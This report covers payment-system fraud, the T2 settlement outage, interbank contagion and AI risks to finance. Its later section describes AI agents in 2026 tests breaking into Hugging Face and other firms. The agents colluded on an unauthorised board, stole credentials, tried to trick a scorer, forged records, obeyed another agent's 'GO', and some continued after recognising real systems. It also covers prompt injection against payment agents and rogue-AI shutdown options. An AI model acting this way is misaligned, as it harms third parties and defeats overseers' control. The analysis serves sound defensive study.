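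A system could also delay unusual payments, for example by holding the first large payment to a new payee until the next working day. That would have given BMP's staff time to cancel most of the 166 transfers. Honest customers would have to wait too, so a delay makes more sense for a payment of R$3 million than for groceries.

### SWIFT's security programme

SWIFT launched its Customer Security Programme in 2016, after the Bangladesh theft and several similar attacks. The programme sets mandatory and advisory controls for the equipment that customers use to connect to the network. These controls include separating that equipment from the rest of the bank's computers, limiting who can log in, and looking for unusual activity. Each customer must report every year whether it meets the mandatory controls. At first customers could assess themselves, but SWIFT later required an independent assessment,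 which a bank's own internal auditors may carry out. Other banks can ask to see the result before they accept a customer's orders, and SWIFT can report customers that don't comply to their supervisors.

SWIFT also sells a service that compares a bank's outgoing orders with its past behaviour and can hold suspicious ones, a check similar to the one that was missing in New York. Because SWIFT runs the service outside the bank, an intruder in the bank's systems cannot easily switch it off.

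The evidence that the programme works is encouraging but weak. Forged orders continued after it began. In October 2017, thieves tried to take about $60 million from Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan, which recovered nearly all of it. Banco de Chile lost about $10 million in 2018. SWIFT reported in 2019 that the typical forged order had fallen from $10 million or more to between $250,000 and $2 million. Thieves may have become more cautious because of better controls, or they may have learned which amounts attract attention. A more convincing test would compare thefts at banks that met the controls with thefts at similar banks that did not.

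The controls are also less effective against trusted staff. In 2018, India's Punjab National Bank disclosed about $1.8 billion in fraudulent transactions. It said employees at a Mumbai branch had sent guarantees over SWIFT without entering them in the bank's main records. Automatically comparing SWIFT messages with those records would have exposed the guarantees, whoever sent them.

### What AI changes for thieves and for banks

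A language model would almost certainly have spelled "Foundation" correctly, but that error stopped only $20 million, and the size of the payment had also raised suspicion. The sanctions match stopped far more, and correct spelling would not have prevented it. Accounts of the theft tend to overstate the misspelling's role, so they may exaggerate how much a thief would gain from better writing.

A more serious danger is that a model that had read a bank's past orders could imitate them, choosing familiar kinds of payee, ordinary amounts and plausible reasons for payment. However, this would limit how much the thief could take. At Bangladesh Bank's normal rate, 35 orders would have taken about a month, giving the bank many chances to compare its New York account with its own records. A large theft still has to be fast or unusual, unless the thief can also falsify those records.

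AI can also be used to deceive the people who approve payments. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. The orders were genuine in the sense that an authorised person had sent them. A bank that confirms unusual orders by phone should therefore call a number it already has on file rather than rely on recognising a voice or face.

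Defenders can use a model to score a payment order before the bank pays it, whereas the New York Fed's manual review began the day after the money left. SWIFT reported in September 2025 that a fraud model trained across 13 banks, without pooling their data, found twice as many known frauds as a model trained at one bank. The test used artificial transactions, so it is only modest evidence of how well the model would detect real thefts.

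Stopping either theft did not require advanced screening. A limit on the number of orders per day would have held most of Bangladesh Bank's forged orders, and a rule against very large transfers at 2 a.m. might have held BMP's. Machine learning is more useful for customers whose legitimate payments vary too much for such rules. Where the check runs matters more than how advanced it is. A fraud model on BMP's own computers would have missed the orders if they entered the system at C&M, whereas the central bank could have checked all of them.

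### AI agents that can pay

Since 2025, payment and technology companies have been building ways for AI agents to spend money without passing themselves off as their users. In April 2025, Mastercard and Visa announced schemes that replace a card number with a token tied to a particular agent, with limits the cardholder controls. In September, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced purchases inside ChatGPT. The shop receives a token that works only for that shop, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time.

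Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published the same month, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. If the user is present, she signs a mandate for the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs one that sets conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200 before Friday. Anyone handling the payment can check the signature, and if there is a dispute, the record shows what she agreed to. In January 2026 Google added a shopping standard that can use these mandates.

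A mandate partly fills the gap left by SWIFT's authentication because it shows what the user approved as well as who sent the order. It does not show that the purchase was sensible. Hidden text on a dishonest web page might persuade the agent to buy worthless tickets for $199, and the payment would pass every check. The mandate would limit the user's loss to $200 but not the total across all users. If the same trick worked on 500,000 people's agents, the losses could reach almost $100 million. Card companies therefore also need to watch for many agents suddenly paying the same seller.

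These schemes are mainly for shopping. Most use cards, so customers can dispute a charge. Google's protocol also has an extension for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Stablecoin payments are usually much harder to reverse. None of the schemes authorizes an agent to send orders between banks over SWIFT or Fedwire.

We can only guess what would happen if a bank gave an agent that authority. Bangladesh Bank's and BMP's losses suggest that the agent should be able to prepare an order but not release a large one, and that a person should confirm new payees through a separate channel. The institution that receives the orders should enforce the limit on the amount, because an agent or intruder that controls the sending bank's software may be able to raise a limit that exists only there.

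## A stopped settlement system and the banks that depend on it

When a settlement system stops, banks cannot pay one another even if they have enough money and their orders are genuine, whereas a forged payment order takes money from one bank. In February 2025, a storage hardware failure that involved no attacker or AI stopped the euro area's system for most of a working day.

### The T2 outage of 27 February 2025

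Banks in the euro area pay one another through T2, which moves money between their accounts at central banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs it with the central banks of Germany, France, Italy and Spain. In 2025, T2 settled an average of 431,067 euro payments a day, worth €1.93 trillion, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026). The average payment was €4.5 million, but half of all payments were for €6,770 or less, because banks also use T2 for their customers' urgent payments. A related system, T2S, settles trades in shares and bonds.

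T2S slowed down and then stopped from 08:07 Frankfurt time, and T2 followed from 10:15, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. A critical component of the storage system had failed, and so had the mechanism that should have taken over from it. The vendor told the ECB that it had never seen both fail together.

T2 had a second site ready, but technicians at first blamed the database. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025), based on interviews and the ECB's messages to banks, reports that switching sites would not have fixed a database error, because the error would have been copied to the second site too. Central bank staff instead spent hours searching through transactions for the mistake before finding, in the afternoon, that the hardware was at fault. They began moving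 to the second site shortly before 16:00, finished at 17:15 and resumed settlement at 18:00. T2 stayed open until midnight to work through the queue.

According to the ECB's annual report, T2 was down for about ten hours and T2S for about eight. The two figures appear to be swapped, because ESMA's starting times show that T2S stopped two hours before T2, and both resumed at about 18:00.

The ECB had told banks to keep adding payments to the queue, as Business Day's *Outage hits ECB's multitrillion-euro payment system* (2025) reported that evening. Some of these payments settled too late for the receiving banks to process them on Friday. More than 15,000 people in Greece, most of them elderly and poor, received welfare payments late, and many people in Austria had to wait for their salaries and pensions. A Dutch broker told Reuters that some of his clients had to pay interest on money they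 had agreed to borrow but never received. Firms that deliver securities late normally pay a penalty, but ESMA (2025) said regulators did not expect penalties for that day or the next.

Friday was the last day of the month, when many public employees and pensioners are paid. If the outage had continued, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with wages that had not yet arrived. A bank that did so would in effect be lending the money, and would lose it if the payment never arrived.

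The ECB's operator replaced the broken component, and the vendor issued updates to fix the weakness. A review listed 20 further actions on monitoring, business continuity, decision-making and communication, and the ECB had completed most of them by the end of 2025. The changes to decision-making may matter most, because settlement resumed in a little over two hours once managers ordered the move to the second site. If they had ordered it at 11:30, when they opened an emergency channel for critical payments, banks could probably have paid one another again by early afternoon.

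New hardware does not prevent other kinds of fault. On 24 November 2025 another major incident delayed the deadline for payments between banks by 90 minutes. T2 also had short outages on 29 June and 6 July 2026, both caused by a software update, according to PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*.

Despite the February outage, T2 was available 99.8 per cent of the time in 2025, above its target of 99.7 per cent. It is meant to run for 16¼ hours on each of about 255 days a year, so the target allows roughly 12 hours of downtime a year. The annual percentage is the same for 12 one-hour interruptions as for a single 12-hour one, but the long outage is far more likely to make wages late.

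### How one bank's silence spreads

The T2 outage stopped every bank at once. If only one bank stops sending payments, the others can still pay but may run out of money, because banks fund much of what they pay out with what they receive the same day. In the invented example below, amounts are in millions and a fault prevents bank A from sending payments.

| Bank | Opens with | Is due | Owes | On a normal day | If A sends nothing |
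|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 40 from A and 10 from C | 50 to C | Ends with 20 | Has 30 and is 20 short |
| C | 15 | 50 from B | 10 to B and 50 to D | Ends with 5 | Receives 30 and is 15 short |

C begins by paying B the 10 it owes. B then has 30 and sends it all to C. C now has 15 − 10 + 30 = 35, but it owes D 50. D therefore receives 15 less than it expected, although it has no dealings with A and may not know that A is in trouble.

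The gap shrinks from 40 to 20 to 15 because B and C would normally end the day with spare money, which absorbs part of the loss. If they had no spare money, D would be missing the full 40. The four payments add up to 150, and without A's payment the banks can still send 75.

This assumes B can split its payment. If the 50 is a single order, B cannot send any of it. C is then 45 short, while B has 30 that it cannot use.

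The banks may also hold back money they could send, which bankers call liquidity hoarding. C might keep its 10 until B pays, and B might keep its 20 until it knows when A will recover. Each decision is reasonable for the bank that makes it, but together they stop all 150, even though A owed only 40 and B and C still have 35 between them. A may also still be receiving money from banks that have not noticed it has stopped paying, which leaves those banks with less to pay anyone else.

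### The New York Fed's simulation

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) made this kind of calculation for the American system Fedwire in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*. All three worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at the time and could use records of real payments. Such studies often need data on individual institutions or transactions that is not normally public, as Money and Banking's *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System* notes, so outsiders would have trouble repeating the work.

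The researchers call their study a "pre-mortem". They assume that an attack has succeeded and calculate what follows, without estimating how likely such an attack is. In the basic version, the attacked bank can receive payments all day but cannot send any, and every other bank makes the payments it actually made on the date being studied. They then calculate how much money each bank would have had left, and count a bank as impaired if its balance falls far below its usual level.

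When one of the five most active banks cannot send payments, banks holding an average of 38 per cent of the rest of the network's assets are impaired. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), lowers this to 31 per cent. Either figure is high for a fault at a single bank, but "impaired" here means unusually short of money, and an impaired bank has not necessarily missed a payment or failed. It could also still borrow, which the basic version of the analysis does not account for.

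The damage varies by region and date, and on some days it is much worse than average. Payment traffic is also uneven in Europe, where T2 settled €2.94 trillion on its busiest day of 2025 and €1.29 trillion on its quietest. An attacker could look up the busy days in advance and choose one, whereas a hardware fault would occur at random. *When It Rains, It Pours* (2025), by the same researchers, notes that earlier work tends to treat cyber incidents and financial conditions as independent, or considers only how an incident might worsen conditions. An attack during a financial crisis could do more harm because banks would already be short of money and suspicious of one another.

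When the researchers also let the other banks hoard cash, the payments that fail to happen can exceed 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. That would probably be well under a tenth of Fedwire's daily traffic, because settlement systems handle far more money than the economy produces. In an average day in 2025, T2 settled about 45 days' worth of the euro area's output, and Fedwire is similarly large relative to the American economy. The missing payments could still do serious harm if they included, for example, the money a clearing house needed by noon.

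The hoarding result is also less certain than the basic one. Eisenbach and colleagues know what banks paid each day, but they had to assume how frightened banks would behave. Much of the hoarding might be prevented if the attacked bank quickly and believably told others when it would recover. But ICBC's staff could not use their company email when their firm was attacked in 2023, so such a message may be hard to send.

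Eisenbach and colleagues also ran a reverse stress test, which starts with a given amount of damage and looks for events that could cause it. They found that interruptions at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could impair a significant part of the network. One such bank would matter little on its own, but small banks often buy the same software and connections from the same suppliers, as C&M Software's clients did in Brazil. A regulator that watched only the five largest banks would miss the risk that a shared supplier could interrupt many small banks at once.

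Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major computer incidents in 2025, and almost a third originated with suppliers or other outside organisations, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). The T2 outage helped cause a spike in February. Each affected firm files its own report, so one fault at a shared system can add dozens to the total.

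### The attack on ICBC's American broker, November 2023

On 8 November 2023, ransomware disabled systems at ICBC Financial Services, the New York brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. Ransomware typically encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The brokerage settled trades in US government bonds for other firms, so the attack was a test of what happens when one participant in a large market goes offline.

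*Inside Wall Street's scramble after ICBC hack* (Bansal, 2023) reports that even the firm's email stopped working and employees switched to Google's. The firm disconnected the affected systems to contain the attack. It soon owed BNY Mellon, its settlement bank, $9 billion for unsettled trades. That was almost 19 times its net capital, the money available to meet claims quickly, which was $480.7 million according to IT Brew's *Ransomware hits world's largest bank, raising concerns about security of financial sector* (2023).

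In the invented example, this is like another bank paying the 40 that A owed and waiting for A to repay it. The $9 billion gap became a debt to BNY, so the firms that were due the money did not immediately go without it. ICBC then sent cash to its brokerage to help repay BNY.

The brokerage and BNY processed trades by hand. A messenger carried settlement data on a USB stick, according to Fortune (2023), and some traders sent their business through other firms. On Thursday BNY asked the Federal Reserve several times to keep Fedwire open longer, the NZ Herald reports. The brokerage said in a statement quoted by Finadium that it had cleared Wednesday's government bond trades and Thursday's repo trades (short-term loans backed by securities).

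BNY also cut its electronic connection to the brokerage and did not plan to restore it without assurance from an outside party. This was prudent, because malicious software might have spread over the connection, but it meant that the brokerage could not return to normal just by repairing its own computers. A bank usually only has to repair its systems after a hardware failure like T2's, but after an attack it also has to convince others that they are safe.

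The market coped, which is encouraging, but the attack was a fairly mild test. The brokerage was modest by Wall Street standards, had a very large parent company and owed most of the money to one large bank that could wait to be paid. If the attack had disabled BNY instead, many more firms would have been unable to settle, and it is not clear who besides the Federal Reserve could have provided credit on the same scale.

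### Central bank credit and backup systems

A central bank can stop a shortage from spreading by lending to the first bank that runs short. In the invented example, a loan of 20 lets B pay C in full, and C can then pay D. The loan allows 35 in extra payments, 20 from B and 15 from C, and B can repay it when A's 40 arrives. Central banks usually require collateral, meaning securities they can keep if the borrower does not repay.

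Credit is less useful if the central bank's own system has stopped. During the T2 outage, many banks presumably had plenty of money in their accounts but could not move it. T2S was also down, so they had trouble providing collateral, and the ECB acknowledges that this delayed some processes. Lending works best when one bank fails and the central bank's records and connections are intact.

Manual procedures can handle only a few critical payments. The T2 emergency channel required banks to submit each payment by hand, and only a few dozen went through. If staff processed 60 payments in the six and a half hours before settlement resumed, they would need more than five years at that rate to process an average day's traffic. The channel accepted only critical payments, such as those involving foreign currencies, so the comparison is a little unfair. But banks mark about 7 per cent of T2 payments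 as urgent, roughly 29,000 a day, and staff could not have processed those by hand either. Small transfers such as wages and pensions had to wait.

ICBC's brokerage did better with manual work, probably because its trades were few and large. But tired staff working by hand may mistype an amount or pay twice, and a thief could try to submit a forged order while the usual checks are off.

A second site can take over the whole workload if it starts and its copy of the data is sound. T2's second site did this well in February 2025 once managers decided to use it. During a ten-hour outage in October 2020, the backup for T2's predecessor, TARGET2, failed to start, so operators had to move the system to another region. They finished the move at about 22:30 on a Friday, and the day's payments did not close until after 3:00 on Saturday, according to Finextra's *Target2 experiences total system failure,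 Sepa payments delayed*.

The ECB then commissioned an outside review that covered tests of switching to a backup. By February 2025 it had finished overhauling its payment system and crisis management in response, but it still took most of the day to switch. Staff usually know in advance that a drill will involve changing sites, so drills teach them how to switch but give them less practice in deciding whether to switch when they are unsure what is wrong. A rule could help, such as requiring managers to switch after two hours unless someone has evidence that the data is damaged. Following such a rule would sometimes copy a database fault to the second site, so operators would also need a clean copy kept elsewhere.

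A separate fallback system runs on different software, so it should survive a fault that disables both sites. The ECB was discussing requirements for one in *Managing long-lasting TARGET2 incidents* (2017). It now has ECONS II, which was presumably the emergency channel used in February 2025. Managers had also activated ECONS II in August 2024, when a fault blocked messages to and from T2 for about two hours, but the ECB says they fixed T2 before anyone needed to settle a payment through ECONS II. The system is meant for very critical payments. A fallback that could handle all of T2's traffic would cost much more, and banks would have to connect their own software to it and keep testing the connection for years in case they needed it.

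Europe's instant payment system, TIPS, might provide some relief because it runs separately and settles within seconds. In December 2025, banks kept an average of €106 billion there during the business day, about 5 per cent of what T2 settles daily. TIPS could cover many salaries and welfare payments if employers and governments could switch to instant payments in an emergency, but it would not replace T2. It is also not fully independent, since banks move money into it from T2, and the February outage partly disrupted it for an hour.

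### When the records are wrong

After an outage, the operator knows it has to restart the system and settle the queued payments. The central banks cleared most of the February backlog overnight. Corrupted records take longer to repair because the system may have kept settling payments from wrong balances, and nobody knows at first which copy of the records is right.

Suppose an intruder, a faulty program or an AI agent with write access changes bank B's balance from 20 to 70 on Monday morning. B pays the extra 50 to C, which uses it to pay D. By the time B compares its books with the central bank's on Monday night, D may have paid several other banks. The central bank could correct B's balance, but B would still have made payments with money it never had. Reversing those payments would take money from banks that received it in good faith, which the rules on final settlement are meant to prevent.

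The second site is little help, since it normally copies each change within moments, including the false one. Operators have to find the last copy they trust, restore it and reprocess every later payment. If they discovered the problem after three business days, T2 would have settled about 1.3 million payments by then. If one in a thousand led to a dispute, staff would have to investigate about 1,300 payments by hand while banks waited to learn how much money they had.

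Eisenbach and colleagues warned that reconciling records after an attack corrupted them would be "an unprecedented task", according to ProgramBusiness' *New York Fed Paper Warns a Cyberattack on Banks Could Cause Major* (2020). Their percentages cover only the case where a bank cannot send payments, so they do not measure this danger.

T2S accidentally created negative positions and balances on 25 and 26 May 2020, according to *TARGET Services incidents in 2020 and ECB response*, slides by an ECB official (Katsalirou, 2021). A simple program could search every account for negative securities holdings, because an account should not contain fewer than zero bonds. It would not find a balance that someone had changed from €20 million to €19 million, because both amounts are plausible.

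Banks would have a good chance of finding that change anyway when they compared their own records with the central bank's. To hide it, an attacker would have to alter both sets of records. But an attacker who wanted only to cause confusion could introduce a few visible errors, which could lead an operator to stop the whole system while staff checked the rest. In February 2025, a suspected database fault kept T2 from moving to a working site for hours, although the data turned out to be sound.

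The main protection is a copy of the records that the live system cannot change. In the United States, banks in an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor store customers' account data every night in a vault disconnected from their ordinary networks. If a bank's systems fail completely, it can use the copy to restore customers' access to their money. The copy does not include payments made since the previous night, and it preserves any errors already in the records. A bank therefore has to keep copies from many nights and check them regularly, or it may not have one from before the corruption began.

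The operator of a settlement system could also keep a separate log of every incoming order, in which old entries cannot be changed. Several times a day, it could recalculate all the balances from a trusted starting point and compare them with the live ledger. An altered balance would show up within hours, when there would be far fewer later payments to sort out. The recalculation program should not share code with the ledger, because an error in shared code would produce the same wrong balance in both.

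## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website distributes AI models, datasets and software. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed that their own models entered other organisations' systems during tests. These cases show that AI agents can gain access without permission, whereas Amazon's coding agent deleted a live system using access Amazon had given it. No developer has named a bank or a network operator among the targets.

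### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a given program and retrieve a piece of data, known as a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone on isolated virtual computers without internet access.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 began exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of those joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging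 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and unauthorised internet access during training |
| 4 July | Agents overload an internal OpenAI service, which goes down |
| 8 July | OpenAI has repaired the service and resumed testing, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
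| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers there |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials for its databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and source code. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Although they could reach much more, the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. In its first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with public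 models or datasets and had checked that its published software was clean.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the break-in. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response, as a weekend had slowed Bangladesh Bank's.

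Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can run on their own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A bank or network operator would be wise to have such a model ready before an attack, partly because attack logs can contain passwords that it should not send to another company.

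OpenAI had software that monitors its agents' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also failed to act on several earlier warnings. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

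For several days, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were. Schneier says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A central bank in Hugging Face's position might have suspected a foreign government during those days.

### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the program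 did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR's explanation is probably the better one, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face could not. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), notes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that some agents had other reasons, including looking for particular solutions or for credentials to share.

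The agents attacked Hugging Face as a determined criminal might, and they did not need to be hostile towards it to do so. Carlsmith's argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources fits this case fairly well. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The case gives less support to the idea that an AI will take care of a network it depends on. In early July, agents overloaded the service that carried their messages, and they lost their message board when OpenAI rebuilt it.

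Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to join, and some tried to stop others from copying private data. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as permission. If a bank let one agent approve another's payment orders, the approval might therefore provide very little protection.

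More than 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained false records that agents had deliberately created. These were small, easily noticed experiments, and METR did not see agents alter the original source of the transcripts. But anyone investigating a forged payment order or a withdrawn route would depend on records of what agents did, so an operator should store those records where its agents have no write access.

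### Why a hub for models and software matters

Companies download models and programs from Hugging Face and build them into their own systems. If an intruder replaced a popular file there, the companies that downloaded it would install the altered copy inside their own defences. The operator of polyfill.io similarly reached visitors to many websites through a script those sites loaded from its domain, but suspending the domain cut off the script everywhere. A downloaded model stays on a company's computers after Hugging Face removes it, so somebody has to find every copy.

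The agents were well placed to alter models hosted on Hugging Face. They had obtained 14 credentials that allowed them to change content in users' accounts and had reached the company's systems for managing source code. An altered model would be particularly hard to detect because it consists of a vast quantity of numbers and may behave normally on most inputs. A bank that used one to screen payments might notice nothing until the model approved a particular kind of fraudulent order. This scenario is conjecture, and Hugging Face found no altered models. A bank could detect a substituted file by checking its fingerprint, as browsers do with scripts, provided it obtained the correct fingerprint from somewhere other than Hugging Face.

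During a test at Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but it ran on 15 real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One of them belonged to a security company that installs packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although nobody had chosen the company as a target.

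If a new package could run on 15 systems in an hour, a malicious update to a popular package could reach far more. Network operators and banks often use the same open-source libraries, so an altered library could affect both at once.

### Intrusions at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic found the PyPI incident and two others after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Six of the runs, about one in 23,500, had led to intrusions. The earliest intrusion took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. When Anthropic published its findings, it had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusions. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 needed only basic techniques to reach a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

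The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because its systems gave the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped its attack. This may mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

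Anthropic had told all three models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, which was untrue because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair account of how they began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and continued each time.

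Anthropic has since reported a fourth intrusion, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta disclosed in August that one of its models got into another company's service, according to CTV News. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Jha's *Another 'rogue' AI incident?* cites a Google executive who said that Gemini stopped in all three cases and that Google made sure the companies knew. Google made no public announcement until the press reported the intrusions in September, and said none was necessary because its safety checks had worked. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) notes that Google had been one of the few AI labs not to disclose a security lapse.

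Anthropic's first three incidents and those at Meta and Google all occurred in tests with the same outside firm, Irregular. A single misconfiguration at Irregular gave all three developers' models access to the internet. This was a common-mode failure, like the one at C&M Software that exposed several Brazilian institutions.

The known cases probably understate how often AI agents enter systems without permission. Developers could find these intrusions because they kept records of the tests, but the victims often could not detect them. Criminals who use agents would not publish their records, so their intrusions could go unreported.

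### What simulated attacks measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, a model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later result was 6 of 10. The improvement may be due to chance, because two models that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons.

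Even a 30 per cent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 per cent. On a real network the attacker's odds would probably be lower, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

In September the institute published results on supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder reaches its victims by tampering with software or services they rely on. It tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Astra carried out a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These percentages depend on a model's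 inclination as well as its skill, so they do not show how often Astra would succeed if ordered to attack.

OpenAI found that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. However, anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can leave out these safeguards, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

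The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* describes tests by the institute in which some models created false identities and impersonated real people to get into protected services. At a bank, the ability to deceive people could matter more than skill with software, because staff and customers can authorise payments.

### How a bank or backbone operator would differ

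The institute's 32-step network had no active defenders. A large bank or carrier has staff who watch for intruders around the clock and could disconnect an agent partway through an attack. How much this would help depends on the organisation. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, while the two companies that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing after weeks or months. Staff at Bangladesh Bank assumed that a printer the attackers had disabled was broken.

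Settlement systems and carriers' routers also run specialised software. AI agents have probably been trained on less text about it than about ordinary web servers, and they have fewer places to practise. This may not protect routers for long, because their manuals are often public. Ding and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, given the right tools, could already predict traffic paths through networks of 50,000 routers.

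SWIFT requires banks to separate the equipment that sends payment orders from their other computers, and many carriers manage their routers over a separate network. This separation should slow an intruder down, but OpenAI had also isolated its agents from the internet, and they still got out. Separation would do little against an agent that entered through a trusted supplier, as the thieves in Brazil did.

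In the PyPI incident, Claude tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and all of them failed. It was not attacking a bank, so this is only slight evidence that payment systems are harder to abuse than software registries.

No one seems to have published a test of an AI agent against a realistic copy of a backbone operator's network or a settlement system. Operators may have run such tests privately and would have good reasons to keep the results secret. The Hugging Face attack makes it plausible that an agent could get into an operator's ordinary office or cloud systems. Whether it could then control routes or settlement is still conjecture.

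### Stopping an agent before it spreads

After a severe alert, OpenAI's staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they must pause the activity. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 80 actions in that time. Cloudflare's faulty clean-up task withdrew prefixes at a rate of about 660 every half hour, and the New York Fed paid four forged orders in 36 minutes. Thirty minutes could therefore be too long for an agent that controls routes or payments. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

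Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes accidents from resistance. He recommends automatic circuit breakers when people lose control of an AI by accident, and gradually stronger measures when the AI is working against them. For cases that nobody could contain, he favours investing beforehand in systems that give an AI less to attack.

OpenAI could stop its agents because they were running on its own computers, and Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself elsewhere. An AI with copies on many organisations' servers would be much harder to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems already run on many machines, so switching off one machine would not stop them. This is why some people have considered disconnecting the network itself.

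### Disconnecting the internet

Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for RAND, analyses three measures that a government could in principle take alone and at short notice: shutting down the global internet, setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to damage electronics over a wide area, and deploying a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found that none of the three is reliable and that all could cause enormous damage.

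According to 112.ua, Vermeer doubts that a shutdown would work because the internet has so many cables and so much redundancy. A government could order the carriers in its own country to withdraw their routes, but networks elsewhere would keep exchanging traffic. If there were 50,000 networks and 99 per cent of them complied, 500 would still be running.

Disrupting DNS might do more harm to people than to the AI, because a program can store the numerical addresses of its other copies, while most bank customers know only their bank's name. Physically disconnecting equipment is more certain to work, but staff would have to do it in a great many places and later reconnect everything.

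A shutdown would also leave the AI's copies intact on any server that still had power. The copies could resume contact when the network returned, so operators would have to find and erase them before then, without the connections they normally use to manage servers. Facebook's engineers needed hours to get into their data centres and repair a much smaller disconnection.

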